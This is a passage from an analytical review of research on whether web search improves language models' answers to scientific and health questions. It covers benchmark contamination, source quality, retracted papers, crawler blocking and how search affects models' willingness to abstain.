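| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
| MedBullets (practice questions) | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% | 75.8% |

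Finding a leaked answer helps the agent. On MedQA, its working answer was right 8 percent of the time just before it found one and 90 percent just after. Seeing only the question's wording helped much less, and links to test sites had no consistent effect. On MedMCQA and MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where such links came up.

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percentage points. The agent scored 24.8 percent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 20.8 percent on the 77 of them without any suspicious link. This estimate is probably too high. The sampling error on a score from 77 questions is nearly 5 points, and the keywords for suspicious links include "test" and "question", which presumably also match unrelated pages, such as those about blood tests. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, and dropping those lowers the score by 1.5 points.

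The true effect could also be larger than the last column shows, since the judge missed about one leak in six and ignored paraphrases. Still, the measured drop is 0.4 points or less on four of the six tests. On MedMCQA, where nearly a quarter of the answers leaked, it is 2.4 points, while search raised the score by about 15. Even if a quarter of the LitQA2 questions in the EMBL experiment had leaked, and web search had answered them all correctly, its score on the rest would be about 60 percent, compared with 17.6 percent from memory.

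Other agents find leaked answers at very different rates. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu Deep Research for none. Gemini's score rose only from 97 to 99 percent when it could search, so it would have answered most of those 60 questions correctly without searching.

Valyu seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, which probably explains its clean record. But curated sources can still contaminate a test if its questions were written from them. When Wang and colleagues gave Valyu 100 questions that other researchers had written from PubMed abstracts, they found contamination in either 65 or 78 of them (the paper gives both figures).

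This last result shows that what counts as contamination depends on what a test is for. Finding the article behind a question is a shortcut in a test of medical reasoning, but it is the task in LitQA2, so a system that finds it deserves the mark. Only a copy of the question and answer contaminates both kinds of test. Readers therefore need to know which pages the agent opened to interpret a high score with search, and Wang and colleagues ask developers to publish these records. They also recommend running tests on a closed collection of pages that is the same for every system.

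### Using the web to confirm a guess

An agent can also score well on a search test without a leak if it already suspects the answers and uses search mainly to confirm them. For example, if a question describes an obscure film and the model suspects the title, it can search for that title, check the details and answer correctly. Its score will then look like evidence of skilled searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how often this happens on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

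The researchers first removed the search tools. Six models still solved between 20 and 45 percent of the BrowseComp questions, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The researchers then returned the search tool but deleted from its collection every document that supported the right answer. The average fell from 26.1 percent without search to 6.2 percent with search. MiniMax M2.5, which did best without search, dropped from 44.5 to 8.0 percent.

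Accuracy after a failed search (w in the earlier formula) was far below closed-book accuracy (m). A model that answered nine in ten questions correctly when it found the evidence would have to find it for about 24 percent of questions to match its accuracy without searching.

The agents' search records may explain this. More than half of the queries used names or ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material, and this share grew as the search went on. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

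The blocked search is an artificial test, because the useful documents were removed from the collection while those chosen to mislead were kept. A real search rarely fails so completely. A lower score may not be all bad, either, because counting right answers doesn't distinguish a model that gives up an unsupported guess from one that adopts a false answer. Giving up the guess may be more useful to a scientist.

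To measure searching without help from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one little-known fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, average scores over four attempts ranged from 28.0 percent for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2 percent for GPT-5.4, while the same models had scored between 51 and 77 percent on BrowseComp. The ranking also changed. Among the open-weight models, GLM 5.1 led on BrowseComp with 68.0 percent but scored 33.9 percent on the new questions, while DeepSeek v3.2 moved from last, at 51.4 percent, to second, at 37.6 percent.

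The new questions don't seem to be harder than BrowseComp's. People who searched for at least two hours before giving up on a question solved 30 percent of a sample from BrowseComp and 31 percent from the new set. So the drop in the models' scores is a fair measure of how much memory had contributed to their BrowseComp scores.

These results support the sceptics' view that scores on older search tests overstate how well agents find things they don't already know. But on facts that no model could remember, searching raised accuracy from almost nothing to between 28 and 43 percent, a larger gain than in many tests of established knowledge. The questions concern news, films, video games, sport, software flaws and earthquakes, so it is unclear how well the figures apply to research papers.

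### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

People often judge the value of search by comparing a model's scores with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a common choice for this because its academic questions are hard enough to leave room for improvement. *LiveBrowseComp* reports such scores for 2026. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2 percent of the exam's questions without tools and 8.0 points more with them. Kimi K2.6 gained 9.0 points and MiniMax M2.5 gained 5.8.

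Both scores in a pair like this come from the same model, unlike in a comparison between two products. The number of attempts and the answer format were also the same, so the 8 points are a reasonable estimate of what the whole set of tools adds for Seed 2.0 on this exam. The model could answer about half of the questions without looking anything up, and tools added roughly one in six of the others.

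The 8 points do not measure the effect of web search alone, because the tools included a sandbox for running Python programs, which can help with a calculation that no web page contains. Counting a question as solved when any of four attempts succeeds raises both scores. With tools, Seed 2.0 averaged 54.8 percent over the four attempts, against 58.2 percent by that count. The difference is also a net figure, so it does not separate out any questions that the tools caused the model to get wrong, or any it got right from a leaked copy of the exam.

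Pairs from different years are even harder to compare. According to figures that Wang and colleagues quote, web access raised Grok 4's score on the exam from 25.4 to 38.6 percent, a gain of 13.2 points, which is larger than Seed 2.0's. But Grok 4 had missed about 75 percent of the questions and Seed 2.0 about 50 percent, so in both cases the tools recovered between 16 and 18 percent of what the model had missed. The scoring methods may differ between the two pairs, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, a smaller gain in points does not necessarily mean that search matters less as models improve, because it can come simply from having fewer wrong answers left to correct.

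## The case that unvetted web pages cannot support scientific conclusions

Supporters and sceptics of web search disagree about how much it improves a model's accuracy. People who hold the third position argue that a scientific conclusion needs better support than unvetted pages, even if the answers are usually right. A model gets the same mark whether it relied on a good study or on a poor page that happened to agree with one. Most of the research behind their case is about health, where a wrong answer can hurt someone and many websites sell treatments.

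### What rigour asks of a conclusion

Medicine has unusually explicit rules for drawing conclusions from published research. A systematic review gathers all the studies it can find on a question, judges each one and combines the results. PRISMA is a 27-item checklist of what the reviewers should report. Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, also publishes a tool for assessing risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study pushed its result in one direction. Together these standards ask for five things:

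- Readers can trace each claim back to the study that first reported it.
- Each study describes its methods in enough detail for others to find fault with them.
- Reviewers weigh studies by quality. For randomised trials, Cochrane's tool covers how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether patients received the assigned treatment, how much data is missing, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported only the most flattering analysis.
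- Reviewers look for evidence against the conclusion, including unpublished trials, because positive results are more likely to reach a journal.
- Other people can repeat the search. PRISMA asks reviewers to give their full search strategy for every database and the date they last searched it.

The computer scientist Ross King, whose team built the robot scientist Adam, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that systems that automate science need "complete provenance", a full record of where their evidence came from.

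Weighing the evidence matters because strong evidence is rare. Cochrane reviewers use the GRADE scale to rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites a study of 1,567 health interventions from a random sample of Cochrane reviews. Only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome, while 34 percent had low-certainty and 24 percent very low-certainty evidence. So for more than half of these interventions, an unqualified statement that the treatment works would overstate the evidence.

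A scientist can learn what one team measured by reading the right paper, without a systematic review. LitQA2 tests this skill. The standards for systematic reviews matter for broader claims, such as whether a treatment works, which depend on many studies that may disagree.

### Ranking by relevance and popularity

Search engines rank pages by relevance and prominence, not soundness, so a popular claim with weak evidence can outrank a less popular one with better support. McNeil, who founded the health-information site Metafact, adds that more is written about popular subjects and that news coverage favours breakthroughs over corrections.

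An audit of five chatbots in February 2025 fits this account. The researchers asked 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. McNeil reports that about one in four answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two in three on the other subjects, where research is patchier and online discussion is prominent. But the researchers worded the questions to nudge the chatbots towards wrong answers, and all five chatbots are now old. A model can also pick up a popular error in training, so the audit doesn't show that search caused the problematic answers.

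The premise is also too simple for health, because Google ranks academic and government sites above commercial ones on medical questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested whether this preference carries over to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the ordinary results. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions into Google and compared the pages cited in each overview with the top five ordinary results.

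Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions. They cited only 44.4 percent of the top five pages, although those that cited anything averaged 8.5 citations each. They drew more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on government services and academic health systems. An automated scorer rated the pages on six criteria for health websites, such as whether a page has a qualified author and discloses its funding. The overviews' sources scored lower than the top five pages on four criteria and about the same on the other two.

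The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. The criteria measure how open a page is about its origins, which is only loosely related to its accuracy. The comparison shows that an AI system can pick somewhat worse sources than the search engine it uses, but not that search engines ignore quality.

### Pages that sell something

Another premise is that many web pages have had no review and some exist to sell a product. Stem cell research is a legitimate field, for example, but many clinics sell unproven treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, often to the parents of sick children. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues asked six chatbots about stem cells and these conditions, with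 questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?"

The team ran 540 queries, using London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto as locations, and the chatbots returned 5,025 links. For-profit businesses selling treatments to consumers accounted for 23.4 percent of them, or nearly 1,200 links. The share varied enormously between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
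|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

About 17 percent of the for-profit links, or some 200, led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis rather than stem cell treatments. The researchers hadn't asked about this therapy for autistic people, and they believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If so, some of the pages that chatbots present as evidence exist only because of how search engines rank results.

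The study counted links, so it doesn't show how often the answers themselves were wrong. A chatbot might cite a clinic's page while warning against the treatment. The questions also concern the market these clinics serve, so the 23.4 percent is a poor guide to scientific questions in general. Llama and Grok had access to the same web but linked to very different pages, which suggests that the developers' choices matter at least as much as what is online.

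Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, counted the sources cited on a more ordinary subject, mental health. In June and July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 20 questions in English, such as how doctors diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder. They asked each question five times in each of two wordings and sorted nearly 11,000 citations by type of publisher. The table compares their results with the stem cell study's.

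| Type of source | Mental health (Nguyen and colleagues) | Stem cells (Simon Fraser University) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and academic | 21.6% | 49.1% |
| Government and public bodies | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Commercial health | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| Advocacy and community groups | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| News | 0.7% | 11.9% |

The categories match only roughly. Commercial sources in the mental health study include publishers like WebMD as well as clinics and drug companies, so the near-identical figures don't mean that sellers of treatments were equally common in both studies. Non-profit hospitals made up most of the rest of the mental health citations, at 11.6 percent.

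The sources cited varied greatly with the type of question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked how well a treatment works, the kind of question a systematic review would address, academic sources supplied 56.9 percent of citations. Commercial sites had their largest share, 33.7 percent, on questions about medication.

Other counts also vary widely. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links from Microsoft Copilot's answers about dietary supplements and classed 72.7 percent as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated medical sites. Even its "verified" group included supplement manufacturers. By contrast, *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) found that over 75 percent of ChatGPT's health sources were established institutions, a category that included news outlets and Wikipedia. The mix of sources depends on the product,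 the subject and what the researchers count as reliable, so no single figure describes the web as a source.

Some pages may have no human author who could answer for their methods. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. It flagged about 16 percent of the 19,154 pages they could read, ranging from 7.3 percent for ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the detector failed to flag nearly a third of a sample of articles from sites known for AI-written content. AI-written text can be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the page whether anyone checked it.

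An experiment on recommendations for local services suggests that the mix of sources affects the answers. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), web search led a model to recommend better nursing homes, and 88 percent of its nursing home answers cited a government source, mostly Medicare's public quality ratings. Search had no discernible effect on the quality of the doctors it recommended. Only 1 percent of those answers cited a government source, and the rest relied on hospital marketing and appointment-booking pages. Choosing a nursing home isn't a scientific question, but the pattern supports a narrower version of the premise, that search helps when someone has already vetted the information and put it online.

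### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Journals also retract papers they have vetted when they find serious error or misconduct, but copies, summaries and news stories about those papers stay online. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools identify retracted papers. Between June and September 2025, they questioned the free versions of nine tools about 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted.

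They asked the tools for an overview of each article's topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They gave the tools the article's keywords for the first two questions and its title and authors for the rest. They asked every question twice. The last three tools in the table are designed for research.

| Tool | Retracted paper in topic overview, no warning (of 15) | All five questions right (of 15) | Marks that changed on repeat (of 75) |
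|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| SciSpace | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Consensus | 6 | 0 | 19 |

Across the nine tools, a retracted paper appeared without a warning in 43 of 135 cases, or about a third. The marking was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The sample is small and mostly medical, and it includes many famous cases. All the tools have changed since the test.

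The most important result here is that none of the research tools got all five questions right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools use static databases that don't keep up with retractions. Retracted papers are a real danger, but in this test the danger was no worse for general chatbots than for tools built to search the literature. Whether curation improves answers overall is a separate question.

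### What a snippet leaves out

Almost all the information needed for a risk-of-bias assessment is in a paper's methods section, but a search snippet usually gives the result. For example, a snippet from Block's mouse study might give the VGlut2 result but leave out the animals' age and sex, so a reader would have no warning against applying it to adult mice or to females. Similarly, a model given only abstracts left out the propagation vector for Sun and Peng's magnetic materials.

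Missing caveats seem to be a bigger problem than false statements in AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy but 21.6 percent for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Even on accuracy, 89 percent of the lost points were for missing content. However, the overviews averaged only 283 words, and the physicians wrote their criteria with somewhat longer answers in mind, so part of the shortfall comes from brevity rather than the use of snippets.

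Snippets also make it hard to tell how much independent evidence there is. Suppose five pages each have a 70 percent chance of being right. If their authors worked independently, the majority would be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five repeated one press release, the majority would be right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single page. A systematic reviewer would count the five pages as one study, but a model that receives only extracts may not be able to tell that they share a source.

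An agent that opens the paper avoids much of this, so the objection is good against quick searches but weaker against careful ones.

### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

A model can read only what publishers let it access. Paywalls are the main barrier to reading research papers, so models are more likely to rely on other people's accounts of a study, such as a free blog post about a paywalled trial.

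Website owners can also turn away AI companies' crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, mainly by using a robots.txt file to list which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among the reputable sites, 60.0 percent barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share rose from 23 percent to nearly 60 percent among reputable sites and from 4.6 to 9.2 percent among misinformation sites.

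Sites can also refuse a crawler's requests regardless of their robots.txt rules. The gap between reputable and misinformation sites was narrower for these refusals. When the researchers sent requests as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent.

Many of these rules aim to keep pages out of training data, which needn't affect search. The more relevant crawler is ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. In May 2025, about 45 percent of the reputable news sites barred it, compared with less than 5 percent of the misinformation sites. If a tenth of the relevant pages came from unreliable sites, pages were spread evenly over sites, and every crawler obeyed these rules, the unreliable share of what ChatGPT could read would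 rise from a tenth to about one in six.

That estimate applies to news and shouldn't be applied to science. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75 percent of the publishers it studied had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, and that blocking was far more common among news sites than other kinds of site. Across the web as a whole, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 6.5 percent of sites blocked ChatGPT-User. Health agencies and open-access journals have less reason than newspapers to block software that fetches pages for readers, though none of these studies compared reliable and unreliable scientific sites.

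### Repeating the search

Anyone can rerun a reviewer's PubMed query with the same cut-off date and get much the same list of papers. A model's web search may return different pages when repeated, because the engine's ranking changes, pages change or disappear, and the model may phrase its queries differently each time.

When Labenbacher and colleagues repeated a question in the retraction test, the mark changed for 90 of 675 answers (13 percent), which gives a rough idea of how much answers vary. The changes ranged from 2 of 75 answers for ChatGPT 4 to 19 of 75 for Consensus. Consensus is a research tool, so some of the instability must come from the language model or the product and would remain with a curated collection.

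Chatbots' answers also change as developers update them. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes researchers who gave chatbots the same task in April and July. In April the chatbots sorted papers into retracted and not retracted, but by July they were marking some as "worth double-checking", which one of the researchers considered useless in practice.

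Of all the premises, this one describes the biggest difference between a web answer and a systematic review, but also the problem that is easiest to fix. A tool could save its queries, the date and a copy of each page it opened. Other people still couldn't count on getting the same results from a new search, but they could check what the model read and look for what it missed.

### What can be said for unreviewed pages

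Defenders of web search reply that a correct answer can come from an unreviewed page. GPT-5.4 made its large gain on LitQA2 with a general web tool, whatever mix of pages it used. The quality of the sources also barely predicted the quality of Google's overviews. The correlation between an overview's marks and its sources' ratings was −0.05 for one set of website criteria and 0.10 for the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. But Agnoli and colleagues point out that Gemini may have answered largely from memory and found its citations afterwards, in which case the sources would have had little effect on its answers.

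Sources can also be reliable without peer review. Scientists routinely use preprints, trial registries, patents and official statistics, none of which goes through a journal's peer review. Peer-reviewed papers can also be wrong. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, one of the 15 papers in the retraction test, appeared in *The Lancet*, which took 12 years to retract it. *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (American Council on Science and Health, 2026) reports that chatbots accepted a made-up disease whose description mentioned a laboratory aboard the starship Enterprise, and that the disease also found its way into the scientific literature. Because peer review can miss such errors, the critics' standards ask reviewers to judge every study, including those in good journals.

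The best reply is that the model's memory has the same flaws as the web, and they are harder to see. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of open-access papers used for training models, and estimated that it contained about a third of them. For 79 percent of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly described between 82 and 88 percent of them as not retracted.

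Web search can correct this, because retractions are usually on record. The free index OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in one sample. The librarian Aaron Tay found that web-based research agents were among the tools that flagged a well-publicised retraction (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*). One famous case is weak evidence, and the 2025 chatbots in the larger test often missed the notices. Still, without search, a model can't find a notice published after its training.

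Critics can answer that a citation helps only readers who follow it, and Agnoli and colleagues note that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. It therefore matters more whether models notice weak sources and whether their citations support what they write. But a scientist who opens the link can find the original study and judge its methods, and the conclusion then rests on the study instead of the web page. Snyder advises people using chatbots to look at the motives of whoever is behind each link, which they can't do when a chatbot answers from memory.

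## Whether search makes models better or worse at declining to answer

Two studies point in opposite directions on whether search makes models more willing to decline. In *EMBL AI Librarian*, GPT-5.4 never declined when it answered 91 LitQA2 questions from memory, although most of its answers were wrong. With web search, it declined seven. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that models declined less often when they could search, even on questions nobody could have answered.

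Each LitQA2 question in the EMBL test has an answer in a published paper, so a model should decline only if it can't find that answer. Half of the questions in the other study have no answer, so a model should decline those however well it searches.

### Questions that have no answer

Xie and colleagues at Apple and Duke University collected 1,188 general-knowledge questions from existing tests, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for subject and length so a model couldn't tell them apart by style. Some unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

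The team's definition of abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should. Under this definition, a model abstains if it says "I don't know", points out a false premise, or asks for clarification, such as which Georgia the user means.

Nine models answered every question with and without a search tool. They could use the tool up to ten times per question, and each search returned three short passages from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's on 84 of 100 sampled responses to unanswerable questions.

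Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. On unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. The paper's headline figures, a 24.0 percent improvement and a 12.8 percent decline, are these changes relative to the starting values.

One small model accounts for much of the decline. Hermes3-3B abstained correctly on 60.8 percent of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5 percent with it. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the study's results, leave it out:

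| Unanswerable questions | Nine models, no search | Nine models, search | Without Hermes3-3B, no search | Without Hermes3-3B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown (146) | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise (192) | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context (256) | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |
| Average | 54.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

The other eight models lost only about 2.5 points on average. On questions whose answer nobody knows, which most resemble open scientific questions, they abstained as often with search as without it. Their losses came from false premises and missing context. (The published average of 54.7 percent is also slightly too high, since the three kinds of question average 54.1 percent.)

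o4-mini became a little worse at declining to answer when it could search more. Its correct abstentions fell from 52.3 to 46.3 percent as its search limit rose from zero to 19. Its accuracy across both kinds of question stopped improving after about three searches.

These results all come from Wikipedia, except for the o4-mini run, which used OpenAI's own search tool. The team also gave six of the models three other sources, including the open web. The first row below is the average for the same six models without search:

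| Source | Answerable questions right | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| Collection of web pages without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Open web | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Models gave their best answers with the open web but were also worst at abstaining with it. They scored less than a point higher with the open web than with current Wikipedia on answerable questions, and nearly four points lower on unanswerable ones. Abstention fell by about 6 points from no search to the open web. This is better evidence that search weakens abstention than the nine-model average, because these six models don't include Hermes3-3B.

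### Why search results discourage "I don't know"

People mostly write about what they know, so few web pages say that something is unknown. A search on an unanswerable question therefore tends to return pages that look like partial answers. For example, Xie and colleagues asked Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, for the coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that Atlantis has no accepted location. After one search, it gave the latitude and longitude of a rock formation in Mauritania.

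To test this explanation, the team had a model label the documents that searches returned for unanswerable questions. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents, depending on which model was searching, contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models correctly abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when all the documents for a question contained such a sign, and 16 to 20 percent of the time when none did.

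These figures don't prove that the documents caused the difference, because a question that many pages describe as unanswerable is probably easier to recognise anyway. In a more direct test, the team wrote ten documents for each question explaining why the information was unavailable and added them to the collection. This raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points. The team suggests that the new documents ranked too low for the models to see many of them.

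Irrelevant results can also supply a wrong answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 general-knowledge questions and deleted the articles containing the answers from a Wikipedia index. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, because search tools normally return the closest matches they have, however poor. 65 percent of the resulting wrong answers copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages.

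### When the extra right answers are worth the lost abstentions

Whether search is worth having depends partly on how many of someone's questions are unanswerable. Suppose that share is u. Using the nine-model averages from Xie and colleagues, search adds (1 − u) × 13.3 right answers per 100 questions and loses u × 7.0 correct abstentions. It comes out ahead as long as

(1 − u) × 13.3 > u × 7.0

which holds until u reaches 13.3 / 20.3, or about two-thirds. If a wrong answer to an unanswerable question counts five times as much as a right answer to an answerable one, the loss becomes u × 35.0 and the limit falls to about 28 percent.

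The result depends heavily on the models and the source. Excluding Hermes3-3B, the limits are roughly 84 and 51 percent. For the six models that searched the open web, they are roughly 68 and 30 percent.

Nobody seems to have measured u for scientists. It's probably small for someone looking up published measurements and much larger for someone planning research, who is looking for gaps in what is known.

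The stricter limit is also unfair to search because it gives extra weight to wrong answers only on unanswerable questions. Wrong answers to answerable questions do harm too, and search corrects many of them. Xie and colleagues report only the share of answerable questions that models got right, so we can't tell how many of the 13.3 extra right answers replaced wrong answers and how many replaced abstentions.

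### The effect of instructions

Telling a model that it may decline has a larger effect than search does. Xie and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the six models, searching Wikipedia:

| Instruction | Answerable questions right | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| The question may be unanswerable, and if so, say "I don't know" | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| The same, with five worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
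| First decide whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Each instruction raised correct abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points. On average, the six models did better on both measures with search and any one of these instructions than with neither. The team didn't test the instructions without search, so it's unclear whether search would still weaken abstention in models that had been told they could decline.

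A clinical study that did not test search found something similar. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, medical cases, some with information missing. A prompt about whether the evidence was sufficient cut the share of responses classed as unsafe overconfidence from 49.3 to 24.7 percent. The size of the reduction depended on which model graded the responses.

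Strong models may need a different kind of instruction. Chandradevan and colleagues tried two remedies for the deleted articles. One was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question, to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. The other changed the search tool, so that it reported finding nothing reliable instead of returning irrelevant passages. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over the study's two sets of questions:

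| Model | Ordinary search | Instruction in system prompt | Tool reports finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |

The two strongest models hardly ever abstained, even when the tool reported finding nothing, because they answered from memory. With ordinary search, Opus 5.5 answered correctly about 41 percent of the time, although no passage it saw contained the answer. It answered incorrectly about 51 percent of the time, but this is probably an overestimate because the marking relied on matching text.

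Answering from memory is reasonable if the user just wants the best available answer, but it's a problem if the user assumes the answer came from the search, as a scientist who asked for sourced answers would.

In the EMBL experiment, GPT-5.4 was told to use only what the search returned, so some of its seven abstentions may come from that instruction rather than from the search itself. If the model had been free to use its memory, it might have answered all 91 questions again.

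A tool that reports its own failures is also hard to build. In the experiment, the tool had information on which articles were missing. The best realistic detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried caught 61 to 71 percent of unanswerable questions but wrongly refused 28 to 36 percent of answerable ones.

### Confidence after a search

A model that never abstains can still be useful if its stated confidence is reliable. Kale tested this on 783 questions about fixed facts from before the models' training ended. Each model gave a confidence score between 0 and 1 with its answer. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

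| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Calibration error, no search | Calibration error, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

With search, all four models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident, which would fit the idea that finding some relevant text raises a model's confidence too much.

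But the numbers don't quite fit that conclusion. If GPT-5 had claimed complete certainty about every answer and got 90.7 percent right, its calibration error would have been 0.093. The reported error is nearly twice that, and the other three models show the same mismatch to some degree. Either the models were also too unsure of some right answers, or the calibration and accuracy figures cover different sets of answers. The study is a reason to distrust a model's stated confidence after a search, but only weak evidence that the model will be too confident.

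### Abstention on biology tasks

The EMBL team also tested abstention on LAB-Bench, using literature search instead of web search. They took four kinds of task: looking things up in databases, working with DNA and protein sequences, planning how to clone genes, and fixing faulty laboratory protocols. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 attempted them with and without passages from Librarian, the team's search system, and could decline any question. The last row of the table is coverage minus accuracy:

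| Average over four tasks | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o, literature search | GPT-5.4, no search | GPT-5.4, literature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70.2% | 64.8% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Precision | 49.0% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy | 35.2% | 35.3% | 50.5% | 54.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 35.0% | 29.5% | 35.4% | 38.1% |

With literature search, GPT-4o answered fewer questions and was right more often when it did answer. It gave as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the search helped. The change was largest on database questions, where the share it answered fell from 46.7 to 32.9 percent and the share of those answers that were right rose from 42.8 to 53.8 percent.

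With search, GPT-5.4 instead answered more questions at the same precision, giving about 4 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Search is therefore worth using for GPT-5.4 only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Most of GPT-5.4's improvement with search came from the sequence tasks, where coverage rose from 85.0 to 98.8 percent and accuracy from 52.5 to 63.8 percent. If its other answers stayed the same, about four in five of the extra answers were right, which would mean the model had been too cautious without search.

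These comparisons are rough because the runs without search used the whole benchmark, while the runs with search used the public part, about 80 percent of it. The change in questions alone could explain a difference of a few points.

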